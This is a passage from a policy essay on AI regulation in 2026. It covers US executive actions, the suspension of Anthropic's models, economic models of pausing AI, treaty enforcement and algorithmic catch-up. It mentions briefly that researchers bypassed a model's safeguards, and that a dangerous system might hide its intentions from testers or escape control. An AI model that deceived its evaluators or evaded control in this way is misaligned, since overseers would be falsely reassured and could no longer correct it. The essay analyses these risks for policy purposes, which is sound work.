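On 2 June 2026, about sixteen months after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed his own, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026). Under it, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models have hacking abilities dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it authorises no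 mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, a legal affairs site, Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system without authority from an existing law or a new act of Congress.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used export controls to bar foreigners from two models that Anthropic had released that week, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

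Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that its own tests showed several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is right, the government withdrew one product because of a risk that others on the market already posed.

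The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. If the controls were an error, they took eighteen days to undo, compared with two years in Colorado. But some effects remained. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them and a significant amount of computing power, with no end date.

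OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and got approval for a wide launch in early July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, as a licensing authority would. The think tank leans left, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion. Both papers generalise from two companies, and OpenAI was answering a request. Still, OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its newest product overnight, so it had good reason to comply.

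The administration finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was still secret in mid-October, and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it let companies share models with foreign governments. A future president could abandon the framework in a day, since there is no statute to repeal. But critics can't propose amendments to a text they haven't read, and a company that depends on officials' goodwill may be reluctant to sue them. The secrecy would also make it hard to see whether officials favoured a friendly company or punished a hostile one.

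The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods and require public disclosure and court review. Anthropic has also asked for a transparent process set out in law. In the United States in 2026, the alternative to a law was what Axios' *AI+ Government* called a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervene case by case without clear rules. Critics of new institutions often compare them instead with an AI industry that governments leave alone.

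### Easy to repeal, hard to correct

These cases suggest that a rule can be easy to repeal but hard to correct. Repeal may need only one signature, while correction requires people to identify what is wrong, agree on something better, and get someone with the authority to make the change. Trump could revoke Biden's order in a day, but nobody saved the reporting rule. Colorado's legislators could postpone their law much sooner than they could fix it.

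Critics who fear that bad rules will last forever can take some comfort in how easily rules are repealed, but that ease isn't evidence that governments remove the bad ones and keep the good ones. The main changes in Colorado and Europe came after heavy political pressure and before the rules had taken effect, so legislators could not have learned from experience how well they worked. Trump revoked Biden's order along with dozens of others on unrelated subjects. People who want AI rules to protect the public have at least as much reason to worry about this record as people who want fewer rules.

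These cases are also a weak test of the fear of lock-in. Companies, officials and campaigners need time to organise their work around a rule, and that never happened with Colorado's duty of care or the EU's high-risk rules. Biden's order was in force for almost fifteen months, but it imposed only two main kinds of requirement on companies. None of these cases shows how hard it would be to abolish a licensing agency that had been running for twenty years.

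Setting a start date well after a law passes seems to help. Legislators in both Colorado and Brussels used the delay to change their minds before their laws took effect. But the delay also gives opponents time to lobby, and a law against an urgent danger can't wait two years to begin.

### What carries over to treaties

Among these cases, the EU's is the closest to a treaty because its rules bind 27 countries. But the EU has a permanent parliament, a civil service that drafts amendments and governments used to bargaining with one another every week. An AI treaty between the United States and China would have none of these. The EU needed eight months to change mainly dates, so the two countries would probably need longer to change a definition, particularly if one of them benefited from the old one.

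Leaving a treaty, however, might take little more than a signature, as ending Biden's order did. Trump's plan to leave 66 international bodies at once came a year after he revoked the 78 actions in much the same way. A government can leave a treaty on its own but needs other members to agree before correcting it, so the difference in difficulty between repeal and correction could be greater for a treaty than for a national law. A member that wants a modest change may therefore find it easier to leave.

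The Regulatory Review noted that commentators saw the Trump administration's influence behind the European Commission's decision to revise the AI Act. A powerful country could press the members of an AI treaty in the same way, whether or not it had joined. But in a treaty between two rivals of similar strength, neither could count on getting its way. This would protect the treaty's limits from one side's lobbying, but also make an outdated limit harder to change.

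Secret rules are even less useful as a model for a treaty. American officials can run an unpublished testing scheme because they need to convince only American companies. China would not accept limits on its developers in return for American limits that it couldn't read. Governments that want an agreement would therefore first have to put their domestic rules in a form that other countries can check.

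## What waiting would teach, and what it would cost

Colorado and the European Union postponed their AI rules before anyone had seen them work, but legislators could still have used the time to learn about AI itself. Waiting has option value only if it brings knowledge while people can still act on it. Holding AI back delays that knowledge if people learn about AI's harms mainly by using it, but gives researchers more time if people learn about them mainly in laboratories.

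### Learning from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans models a government that decides how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Adoption brings benefits, but AI may also do harm that outweighs them. The government can find out only by adopting AI, and wider adoption makes it more likely to discover the harm. If half of the places that could use a harmful AI adopt it, the government has a 50% chance of discovering the harm by the end of the first period.

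Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and that a harmful AI also does 4 of damage. A government that could never learn anything would adopt AI only if it put the chance of harm below 25%. If it learns from use and can reverse its decision, it should adopt AI everywhere at any chance below 40%. At 35%, for example, it expects to lose 0.4 in the first period. But it will then know the truth, and there is a 65% chance that it can carry on and gain 1 in the second period, so on average it comes out 0.25 ahead. (A sign error in Gans's draft would put the limit at 67%, but the draft's own equations give 40%.)

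The advice changes if the government can't reduce its use of AI later, even after discovering harm. At 35%, it should now adopt no AI. At 20%, it should be more cautious and start with about two thirds of the possible uses, then extend AI to the rest if no harm appears. At 28%, it should try AI in about 43% of the possible uses to find out more, even though it would refuse AI if it had no way of learning.

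Acemoglu and Lensman, who favoured gradual adoption, assumed that people learn about AI's harms over time, however little anyone uses it. Gans calls this "lab learning". It gives a government no reason to adopt AI early, and if adoption is irreversible, it gives an optimist (someone who expects AI's benefits to outweigh its harms) a reason to hold back. The table shows how each way of learning changes the best speed of adoption, compared with learning nothing.

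| How the government learns | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| From real use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, often faster for a pessimist |
| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Laboratory tests work well for products that behave the same way outside the laboratory, such as drugs. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. Gans gives the example of schools, where AI that writes essays might discourage students at first but give them personal teaching over the longer term. A test before release would probably catch only the first effect. AI's most dangerous abilities are often easier to test in advance. For example, testers don't need to let a model attack a real bank to measure whether it can break into a bank's computers.

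Gans writes about lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and leaves catastrophes aside. A government in the model has to suffer the damage once to learn about it. If the damage is 1,000 instead of 4, even a government that can reverse its decision should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below about 0.2%. If the damage is extinction, the government has no second period in which to use what it learned. The model is therefore a good argument against delaying most everyday uses of AI, but it doesn't support building a system that might escape control as a way to learn about the risk.

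Learning about a harm is also not enough if people can no longer replace the technology. Governments got rid of leaded petrol and CFCs once they understood the damage. But Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, points out that electric cars competed with petrol cars in the early twentieth century, and drivers have only recently begun to return to them, decades after scientists knew that petrol cars polluted more. Gans still finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than forbidding a technology in advance, because it makes them take possible harms into account. This approach again depends on someone surviving the harm to collect the money.

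### When good news misleads

A year without a disaster makes a technology look safer, and a company that wants to continue may trust that too much. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies a company that develops a technology in stages and learns privately how dangerous it is. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn, how fast, or whether it can learn anything. Given the same evidence, the company wants to go further than the regulator, perhaps because other people would bear some of the harm. Development is irreversible because people who have learned to build a bomb, for example, can't unlearn it.

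Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a simple rule gives the regulator the best result in the worst case. The company pays a fixed fee to take part, pays nothing extra for each further stage of research, and must stop at a hard limit, however optimistic it is. Below the limit, the company's own judgement is useful, because any news bad enough to make the company stop would make the regulator want to stop too.

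The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a line of research is dangerous and, if it is, a 10% chance each year that a warning appears. After ten years without a warning, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to about 8%. A company willing to accept a 25% risk would have continued the whole time, growing more confident each year, while a regulator willing to accept only 5% would still want the research stopped. If the regulator had only taxed each stage of the research, there would have been no limit on how bad the outcome could be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think this pattern is natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic that starts with biotechnology.

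They want the regulator to adjust the limit, but only in response to what it has learned, not because the company says it feels confident. This supports thresholds that an expert agency can revise, but it assumes that the regulator can measure how far development has gone. Computing power is easy to measure, but as algorithms improve, companies can get further without exceeding a cap on it.

### Two kinds of waiting

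Critics of new institutions want to delay rules while AI advances, and supporters of a pause want to delay AI while safety research advances. Evidence that people learn mostly from using AI favors the critics over supporters of a pause, and evidence that they learn mostly in laboratories favors the supporters.

When a government delays rules, AI companies learn from the delay because they build the models and see how customers use them, but officials learn only what reaches the news and what the companies choose to tell them. If the government postpones every rule, including any duty to report test results and accidents, it gives up much of the knowledge that was supposed to make waiting worthwhile.

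Hanson doubts that delaying powerful AI would teach people much about controlling it either. In a note added to his September 2026 essay on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that people mostly learn to control things by observing examples and trying to control them, and a delay would leave them without examples of powerful AI. He also sees little reason to think that researchers are close to dramatic gains in control. A commenter replied that a pause could help without such gains, because companies in a hurry make careless mistakes that they could avoid by applying what safety researchers already know. The commenter attributed nearly half the risk of an unregulated race to foolish mistakes, but gave no evidence for that estimate.

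Hanson's objection is strongest against a halt long before anyone has built a dangerous system, because researchers would have to guess what the system would be like. The objection is much weaker against a halt in which researchers can study a very powerful, unreleased model that the public does not yet depend on.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion by calculating how long people now alive should want to wait. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will die without it. In his simplest version, the choice is between launching immediately and never launching. Without a launch, people live another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live about 1,400 more years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. Launching raises average life expectancy as long as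 the chance of failure is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, slightly more than 40.

Nearly all of this comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if it also made life twice as good.

In the next version, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. Everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch, so a longer wait means fewer people live to benefit. The table gives some of the optimal delays Bostrom calculates.

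| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

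In Bostrom's model, the longest delays come when research progresses at a moderate pace. Slower research leaves little to gain from waiting, while faster research soon makes further waiting unnecessary. Even with the longest delays, the risk at launch can still be high. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch under his formula is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, however high it was at the start.

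The results also depend heavily on assumptions about what people want. With a 50% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch now. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, it is again best to launch now. These tables shouldn't be used to pick a launch date, and Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

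In a later version, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once the system exists, because researchers can study it directly and use it in their work. They cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months and 25% for the following year, which together removes almost half of the remaining risk. Progress then slows. The best pause therefore comes after developers have built the system and before they release it widely, and usually lasts from a few months to a few years. In one scenario, for example, the system is five years away, the risk is 20% today, and the best pause is about nine months.

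The model's results for those five years give less support to people who want a slowdown now. In the model, if developers could choose how fast to build the system, they should build it at once, pause for about sixteen months and launch 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise would. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom also adds safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best plan is then to launch early after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. In the scenario where the system is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing shortens the wait and leaves the risk slightly higher. He points out that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans.

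Much of this argument depends on assuming a sudden burst of safety progress. If a dangerous system could hide its intentions from testers, as Barnett feared, researchers might spend those sixteen months gathering results that falsely reassure them. Someone would also have to recognise the right moment for a short pause and order it within weeks. A leading company might do this voluntarily, but a government could do it only if it had already hired the experts and passed the law. Bostrom's preferred pause may therefore need institutions set up before the danger appears. He lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire, and doesn't treat his model as a policy recommendation.

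### What a year of delay costs

Carlsmith accepts the structure of Bostrom's argument but uses different numbers. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming that people have 40 years left on average and the same chance of dying in each. Carlsmith thinks this is much too high, and for a short delay he is right. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% of the population a year. Most people are fairly young, so their risk is low at first and rises later.

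If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, using an annual death rate of 0.75% in Bostrom's formula lengthens the best delay from 9.4 years to about 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. Twenty years is probably an overestimate, because today's population would age during the wait and die at a higher rate.

Carlsmith also considers the chance that something other than AI, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation. He puts this at 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% a century. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both kinds of risk, he calculates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

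Suppose the risk from AI starts at 10% and each year of delay cuts the remaining risk by a tenth. The first year removes one percentage point. After three years, another year would remove less than 0.75 points, so someone who cares only about people now alive should want to launch. Someone who cares only about whether civilisation survives should wait about 22 years, until another year would remove less than 0.1 points. Their preferred launch dates are almost two decades apart, even though they agree about how dangerous AI is and how fast research is going.

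The 0.1% is a rough guess, and it could rise. Existing AI could make it easier to design a pandemic while everyone waits for safer AI. If the background risk to civilisation rose above 1% a year, waiting would add more risk than it removed in this example, even in the first year. Carlsmith calls a rise of this kind his biggest doubt about long delays. He also criticises people who would pause for a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast research is reducing it. If a 1% risk falls by a tenth in a year, the delay gains only 0.1 points, which barely offsets the background risk to civilisation and is far too little to justify waiting for the sake of people now alive.

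Better medicine would make waiting less dangerous. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that a treatment would slow ageing by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence at a lower risk of death than they would now face by waiting ten.

Carlsmith's calculation assumes that governments can make a pause effective and will lift it once another year would do more harm than good. The fear that they would never lift it is a separate objection, which these figures don't address.

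### Whose lives count

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, is angry that Bostrom left out future generations, especially because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to them. In 2003 Bostrom argued that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make human extinction less likely. Häggström thinks scholars must take responsibility for which question they write about first, because policymakers may act on the answer before the scholars publish on the other question.

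Häggström also objects that the model leaves out what living people want. He thinks most would refuse even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. This is a fair demand, but it applies to a long pause too, since those who impose one would also be deciding for other people whether they live or die.

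Bostrom responded to similar criticism from readers by writing that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He considers it worth working out separately, as one part of a more complicated moral view. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. One reader replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out, and that hardly anyone is indifferent to extinction.

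The reader has the stronger argument. Someone can value a living child far above a person who might be born in the year 3000 and still think that extinction would be much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive. Bostrom's model can't represent that belief, but people who hold it can still use the model to see how much they are asking of the sick and the old, who would gain most from an early launch and are least able to wait.

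### Can institutions keep up?

Bostrom and Carlsmith measure useful delays in months and years, while governments often need years just to agree on what to do. The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 and written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly but evidence about its risks is slow to appear. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that governments can't always wait for perfect evidence, but acting on too little is also risky. The safety report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, so neither side can claim its support.

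A United Nations scientific panel made the same point in July, warning that governments need science to guide them on AI but may get clear answers only after the chance to use them has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio also co-chairs that panel, so the two reports aren't fully independent. Even collecting the evidence has been difficult. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report couldn't keep pace with AI, so they had to publish an update between the first and the second.

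Forecasts of when AI will become far more powerful vary widely. Häggström reports that Amodei, early in 2026, expected what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" perhaps by the end of that year or a few years later. Amodei has a commercial interest in AI, but he was arguing for a slowdown when he forecast in September that a swarm could take over the internet within a year. Winter and Bullock think there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, and Ball expects superintelligence within twenty.

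Forecasts of slower change usually rest on bottlenecks. According to the safety report, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, AI progress between 2026 and 2030 could slow or level off for lack of data or energy, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. Amodei says this speed-up has already begun, which would make a plateau less likely, though researchers, whether human or AI, still need chips and electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor's slower forecast is mainly about how long hospitals, factories and offices will take to change, so a burst of progress inside AI companies wouldn't refute it.

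These dates matter because some institutions take much longer to build than others. The START treaty took nine years to negotiate. If a dangerous system is two years away, a treaty that slow would come too late. If the system is ten years away, negotiators have to begin within a year, and if it is twenty years away, they can spend eleven years learning first. Measures that don't need a new treaty are faster. The EU changed its AI Act in eight months, and the American government restricted Anthropic's models within days of their release. Someone who expects superintelligence in two years has a strong reason to want testing and emergency powers now, but only a weak reason to want a treaty, unless governments can negotiate it far faster than they negotiated START.

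Most people are unsure which forecast is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger has a 25% chance of arriving in two years, a 25% chance of arriving in ten and a 50% chance of arriving in twenty. A nine-year negotiation that begins now would have a 75% chance of finishing in time. If governments wait five years, that chance falls to 50%. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if what they learned in those five years made a timely treaty at least one and a half times as likely to work.

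## Whether a worldwide limit on AI would become permanent or collapse

A treaty that governments finished in time would still have to stay in force for as long as the danger lasted, and then end. Some critics expect a worldwide limit on AI to do neither. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in 2023, thinks governments are unlikely to achieve a worldwide pause that does what its advocates want. If they did, Belrose argues, the powers they needed to enforce it would make a permanent global tyranny too likely.

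A critic can consistently argue that a worldwide limit on AI would collapse and that, if it didn't, it would become permanent. But nobody can give both objections full weight. If a limit has a 70% chance of collapsing completely within a few years, it has at most a 30% chance of becoming permanent.

### Surveillance and force

Barnett, who feared that a short pause would turn into an indefinite one, also asks what it would take to sustain an indefinite pause. He compares enforcing a ban on advanced AI to closing tax havens. Most governments would gain from agreeing on a minimum tax on capital, but they have never managed to close the havens, because each haven profits by undercutting everyone else. A country that broke an AI ban could gain far more, and Barnett thinks it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments would probably need something close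 to a world government to prevent this, and might have to go to war with countries that refused to join.

Enforcement would also become more intrusive as computing got cheaper. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945. If a worldwide ban made chips ten times as expensive, falling prices would cancel out the increase in seven to ten years. Algorithms would be even harder to control, because small groups can improve them and publish the results. The police would have to stop people from sharing ideas. Barnett concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He thinks the damage could outlast the pause, much as East Germans still vote for socialist politicians more often than West Germans do.

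He would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he thought the arguments for one were too abstract in 2023, before the attack on Hugging Face.

How much surveillance a limit needs depends on what governments want to detect. Inspectors can watch chip factories and large data centres without watching ordinary people. Carlsmith finds even this somewhat frightening, but thinks governments would need a much more frightening system to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was secretly improving AI algorithms. Governments that accept some secret research therefore need far less surveillance, but their limit probably won't last as long.

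### What AI would add to a tyranny

Rulers who relied on AI soldiers and officials would be hard to overthrow. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a government could also use AI to search vast amounts of data for dissenters. If a global government had these tools and no rival states, its constitution might last for an extremely long time.

The same work recommends *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, as the best long treatment of the subject. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can. An institution's goals normally change because its leaders die, their successors reinterpret the founding documents, and its staff rebel or lose interest. With AGI, the founders could store their goals in an AI system that understood them in detail.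 They could keep identical copies in many places and compare them regularly to find and repair any that had changed. When a new question arose, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask it what the founders would have wanted. It could also check the decisions of its AI officials and soldiers against the stored copies.

Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer if no outsider were strong enough to overthrow it. They argue that this would be technically feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it. It would also require developers to know how to make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it.

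A company, a general or a national government that controlled AGI after an unregulated race could do the same without a treaty. A ban that kept everyone from building AGI would deny it to the enforcers too, and they would have to rely on human inspectors, who retire and change their minds. Less advanced AI could still help a government find dissenters, but the danger of near-permanent rule is greatest if the enforcers can build the systems they forbid to everyone else.

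### No neutral judge between rivals

That could happen even if nobody planned it, because a government would find it hard to let a rival judge its AI. Carlsmith thinks a national AI regulator could work like the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft without building any. The regulator could tell a company to stop or go ahead without controlling any AI itself, and companies could still compete and keep their secrets.

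The United States and China have no such neutral authority above them. Suppose an American company wanted permission from an international body to train a more capable model. The inspectors might need to see the company's most valuable technical secrets to judge whether the model was safe. If some inspectors were Chinese, or secretly worked for China, the American government would assume the secrets had leaked. Any leak could also help secret projects elsewhere and shorten the time the limit could hold.

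Governments could get around this problem in several ways, but each has a serious drawback. They could share their research freely, but the country in the lead would lose its advantage. They could refuse all permissions, but then the limit would have no way to end. They could merge their work into one joint project, or let one country or alliance build overwhelming military strength and impose the rules on everyone else. Either of these last two options would let the same people control the most powerful AI and forbid others to build it. MIRI's draft treaty could lead to the same result, since one of its suggested conditions for lifting the halt is a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence.

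This concentration of power is Carlsmith's biggest worry about restraining AI, though he leaves open whether restraint would make it more or less likely than an unrestrained race would. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring openness and adding sunset clauses. These safeguards would help while the member governments could still enforce them, but the governments couldn't use a sunset clause to end a project that had become stronger than all of them.

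### How quickly an outsider could catch up

People who expect a limit to collapse point out that, as algorithms improve, an outsider who carries on while the leaders pause can eventually match them with far fewer chips. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of g each year, an outsider with a fraction s of the computing power the leader used catches up after ln(1/s) ÷ ln(g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

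The computing power a language model needs to reach a given performance halves about every 8.4 months, according to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Carlsmith rounds this to eight months. At that rate, an outsider with 10% of the leader's computing power needs 3.3 halvings to catch up, or about 2.2 years. An outsider with 1% needs twice as many, or about 4.4 years. The 95% interval for the halving time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the outsider with 10% might need from 15 months to four years.

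*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto one scale and estimates a sixfold gain a year. At that rate, the two outsiders would catch up in about 1.3 and 2.6 years. But results from different families of models ranged from no gain to a fiftyfold gain. With no gain, neither outsider would ever catch up, while with a fiftyfold gain, the one with 10% would catch up in seven months.

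Copying an ability that someone else has demonstrated may be easier than reaching it first, because followers know it can be done and can train their models on the output of a better one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at this kind of progress and, using models from 2023 to 2025, estimates a yearly gain of 16 to 60 times. Its overall forecast for the following year is a gain of 20 times, with an 80% chance that the figure lies between 2 and 200.

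| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for an outsider with 10% of the leader's computing power | Time for an outsider with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (halving every eight months) | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 20 times | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |

The last row is the least reliable. Commenters on the longer version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the results varied from about twofold to nearly 30,000-fold between levels of ability. They also suspected that developers had tuned newer models to do well on the tests. But one of the main critics agreed that threefold a year was too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

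If the leader paused at a safe level, an outsider becomes dangerous only by going further than the leader did. Suppose that, with today's algorithms, a dangerous system would take ten times as much computing power as the leader used. An outsider with 10% of the leader's computing power would then need algorithms a hundred times as efficient, which would take as long as the table gives for an outsider with 1%. It would also have nobody to copy once it passed the leader. Governments can therefore gain time by stopping well before the danger point, but they would have to act on weaker evidence and give up more of AI's benefits.

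### A limit that loosens by itself

The same arithmetic applies to a treaty's threshold. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under that limit after a hundredfold gain in efficiency, which would take 4.4 years at the slower rate and 2.6 at the faster one. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold or stop the research that makes training more efficient, as MIRI's draft tries to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions the option of monitoring a large amount of computing power from the start, so that governments don't have to extend their monitoring repeatedly.

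A limit on ability would avoid part of this problem. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A company would cross each limit only once it could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Better algorithms wouldn't loosen such a limit, because they lower the loss just as more chips do.

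Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but warned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable system. A loss limit also doesn't help inspectors find a secret project, because they can't test a model they don't know about.

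### Would a pause slow the pursuit?

All of these catch-up times assume that algorithms keep improving at their past rate, but researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a pause would leave them with fewer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in computing also drives progress in algorithms. In its model, when computing power grows more slowly, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows more slowly. But this assumption rules out that AI could rapidly improve its own software without more chips, which is what people who fear a secret project worry about most.

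Some improvements also help mainly at large scale. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from small models to measure each one's contribution. These improvements, combined with others from published studies, accounted for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. The researchers attribute most of the rest to changes that help more as models grow, chiefly the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one.

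Even a hundredfold gain over those eleven years would average only about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, an outsider with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need five and a half years to make up for the shortfall, and one with a hundredth would need eleven. This is encouraging for a limit meant to hold against small groups. It is less encouraging for a limit on a government with a tenth of a leading company's chips, because such a government could train far larger models than Gundlach and colleagues tested, and their result for large models is an extrapolation.

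Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for the scale of their training to change much. If so, much of the progress they measure doesn't depend on growing computing power, and a secret project with as many chips as these companies might be able to match it.

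AI may also do more of the research. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to METR, an independent evaluator. The evidence is hard for people outside Anthropic to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, all the times in the table would halve. An outsider would still need capable AI and the chips to run it, but it could use models whose weights are already public.

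Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could be reasonably confident that a limit on computing power would hold for a few years, and perhaps for quite a bit longer. He has serious doubts that it would hold for decades. Even if both superpowers stopped building data centres, each might expect the other to continue studying algorithms in secret, and would then have a reason to do the same.

### Cheating from inside the treaty

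A country can also join a treaty and enforce it badly. *A Narrow Path*, a treaty proposal from ControlAI, would halt work on the most powerful models for 20 years. The plan relies on national regulators that are independent of politicians and can stop training runs, prosecute staff and dissolve companies. China would struggle to create such a regulator, because its agencies answer to the Communist Party. The two agencies that now lead on AI tend to enforce rules in campaigns, selectively and unevenly, as the state or the Party directs. A regulator under pressure might overlook a little underreporting at first and later ignore a whole training run.

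Local officials in China can undermine a rule even when the national government wants it enforced, because Beijing rewards them for growth and investment. When Beijing tried to clean up the air between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. They stopped only after Beijing sent its own inspectors. Provinces now compete for AI companies and data centres, so they might protect those as well.

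Companies can also evade a limit without their government's help. They might buy chips on the grey market, or train several models that each stay below the threshold and then combine them. A government's interest in complying may also change. China has a reason to comply while it depends on foreign chips, but it would have less to lose by leaving once it could make enough advanced chips itself. The United States depends less on other countries for AI, so it already has less to lose by leaving.

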